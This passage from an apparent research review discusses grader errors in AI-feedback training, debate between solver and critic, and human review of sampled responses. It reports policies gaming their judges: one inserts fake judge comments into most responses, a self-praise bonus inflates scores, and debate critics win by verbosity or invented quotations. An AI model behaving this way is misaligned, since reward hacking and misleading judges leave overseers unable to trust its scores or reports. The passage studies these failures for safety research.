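| As often as checked ones | 3.0% |
| Twice as often | 5.4% |
| Five times as often | 12.6% |
| Ten times as often | 24.6% |

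Some evidence supports a link. The judges that Mahmoud and colleagues studied made the same kinds of error in similar proportions in medicine and science, so developers who find an error in one field have reason to look for it in another. Frick and colleagues found a moderate correlation between accuracy on verifiable answers and users' ratings, which is also evidence of a link, though weak.

Error rates vary much more than the types of error. Before training, GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit on 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria. The grader test by Yu and colleagues allows a closer comparison because the same grader assessed both checkable and uncheckable criteria.

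| Type of defective response | Undeserved credit, checkable criteria | Undeserved credit, other criteria | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 10.5% | 13.9% | 1.3 |
| Irrelevant | 1.1% | 2.3% | 2.1 |
| Wrong but plausible | 3.2% | 8.7% | 2.7 |
| Adversarial | 21.4% | 13.7% | 0.6 |

These error rates come from a grader scoring artificial responses, so they don't measure how often a policy fails. But even within one system, the ratio varies more than fourfold with the type of response, so a ratio measured early in training could be badly wrong once the policy makes different kinds of mistakes.

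Training can also improve one measure while worsening another. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, responses included more of the required content but became less factually accurate. Wang and colleagues added a bonus for self-praise in a run on instruction-following tasks. That run scored 23.7 on IFBench, which tests instructions that programs can verify, compared with 33.3 for training without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, the run with the bonus scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. The researchers suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may share the preferences that the policy had learned to exploit.

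Using an audit's results in training can make the audit a worse guide to behaviour it doesn't check. If training penalises failed citation checks, the policy will learn to pass them, but unsupported claims in its other responses may still be rewarded. The failure rate on checked prompts then falls without any improvement elsewhere. Developers could test for this by keeping the checks for one principle out of training. They could use citation checks to correct the reward, for example, and use arithmetic checks only to measure whether the policy had also become more careful with numbers. An improvement in arithmetic would be evidence of transfer, though not strong evidence of transfer to principles as different as tact or compassion.

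None of the studies discussed so far runs that test, and none uses program checks on sampled responses to estimate or correct errors in a reward based on a constitution. Such a study may exist, but for now the case for auditing constitutional training this way relies on results from rubrics, judges and weak tests.

### Human review and debate

People can review a random sample of the responses that programs cannot check. Suppose experts review 200 responses from the unchecked 80% of prompts and find that 30 violate a principle. The failure rate among those prompts is then about 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 20%. Combining this with the 3% rate on the other prompts gives an overall rate of 12.6%, with an interval of about 9% to 17%. The reviews narrow the range for the overall rate from 80 percentage points to about 8. The estimate assumes that the experts are right, which is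 less certain for subtle principles than for arithmetic. Expert review is also too slow to provide a reward for every response.

Debate is meant to improve the judge that supplies those rewards. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested it in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a language model acts as the judge. A solver writes an answer and a critic argues that it is wrong. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. One policy, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, learns both roles, while the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays frozen.

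The researchers used mathematics problems so they could measure hacking against known answers, but they kept those answers out of training for both the debate and the ordinary judge. For comparison, they trained a third policy directly on the known answers.

| Reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge, and about 90% of its responses contained them by 30% of the way through training. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. For principles that nobody can check, this difference matters more than how much of the gap debate closed, because developers who can't measure accuracy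 can't tell when to stop training. They need a method that remains stable if they train for too long.

In debate, the critic can also learn to mislead the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues report that a concurrent study, using smaller models and easier problems, found that debate improved accuracy while the critic increasingly exploited the judge. Debate training also takes more steps, because the policy has to learn two roles and the researchers used a learning rate four times lower for stability.

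The researchers do not know whether the benefits extend beyond mathematics. A critic can point to a wrong step in a proof, but in a dispute about fairness or tact, a persuasive argument may be harder to tell from a sound one. Debate could therefore fail on principles like fairness and tact, where it is most needed.

Programs might still help in such debates. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic often invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. A program could search the solution for each quotation and penalise the critic for any that were missing. Kenton and colleagues did not test this, and as in the migraine example, the program could confirm only that a quotation was real, not that it supported the critic's argument.
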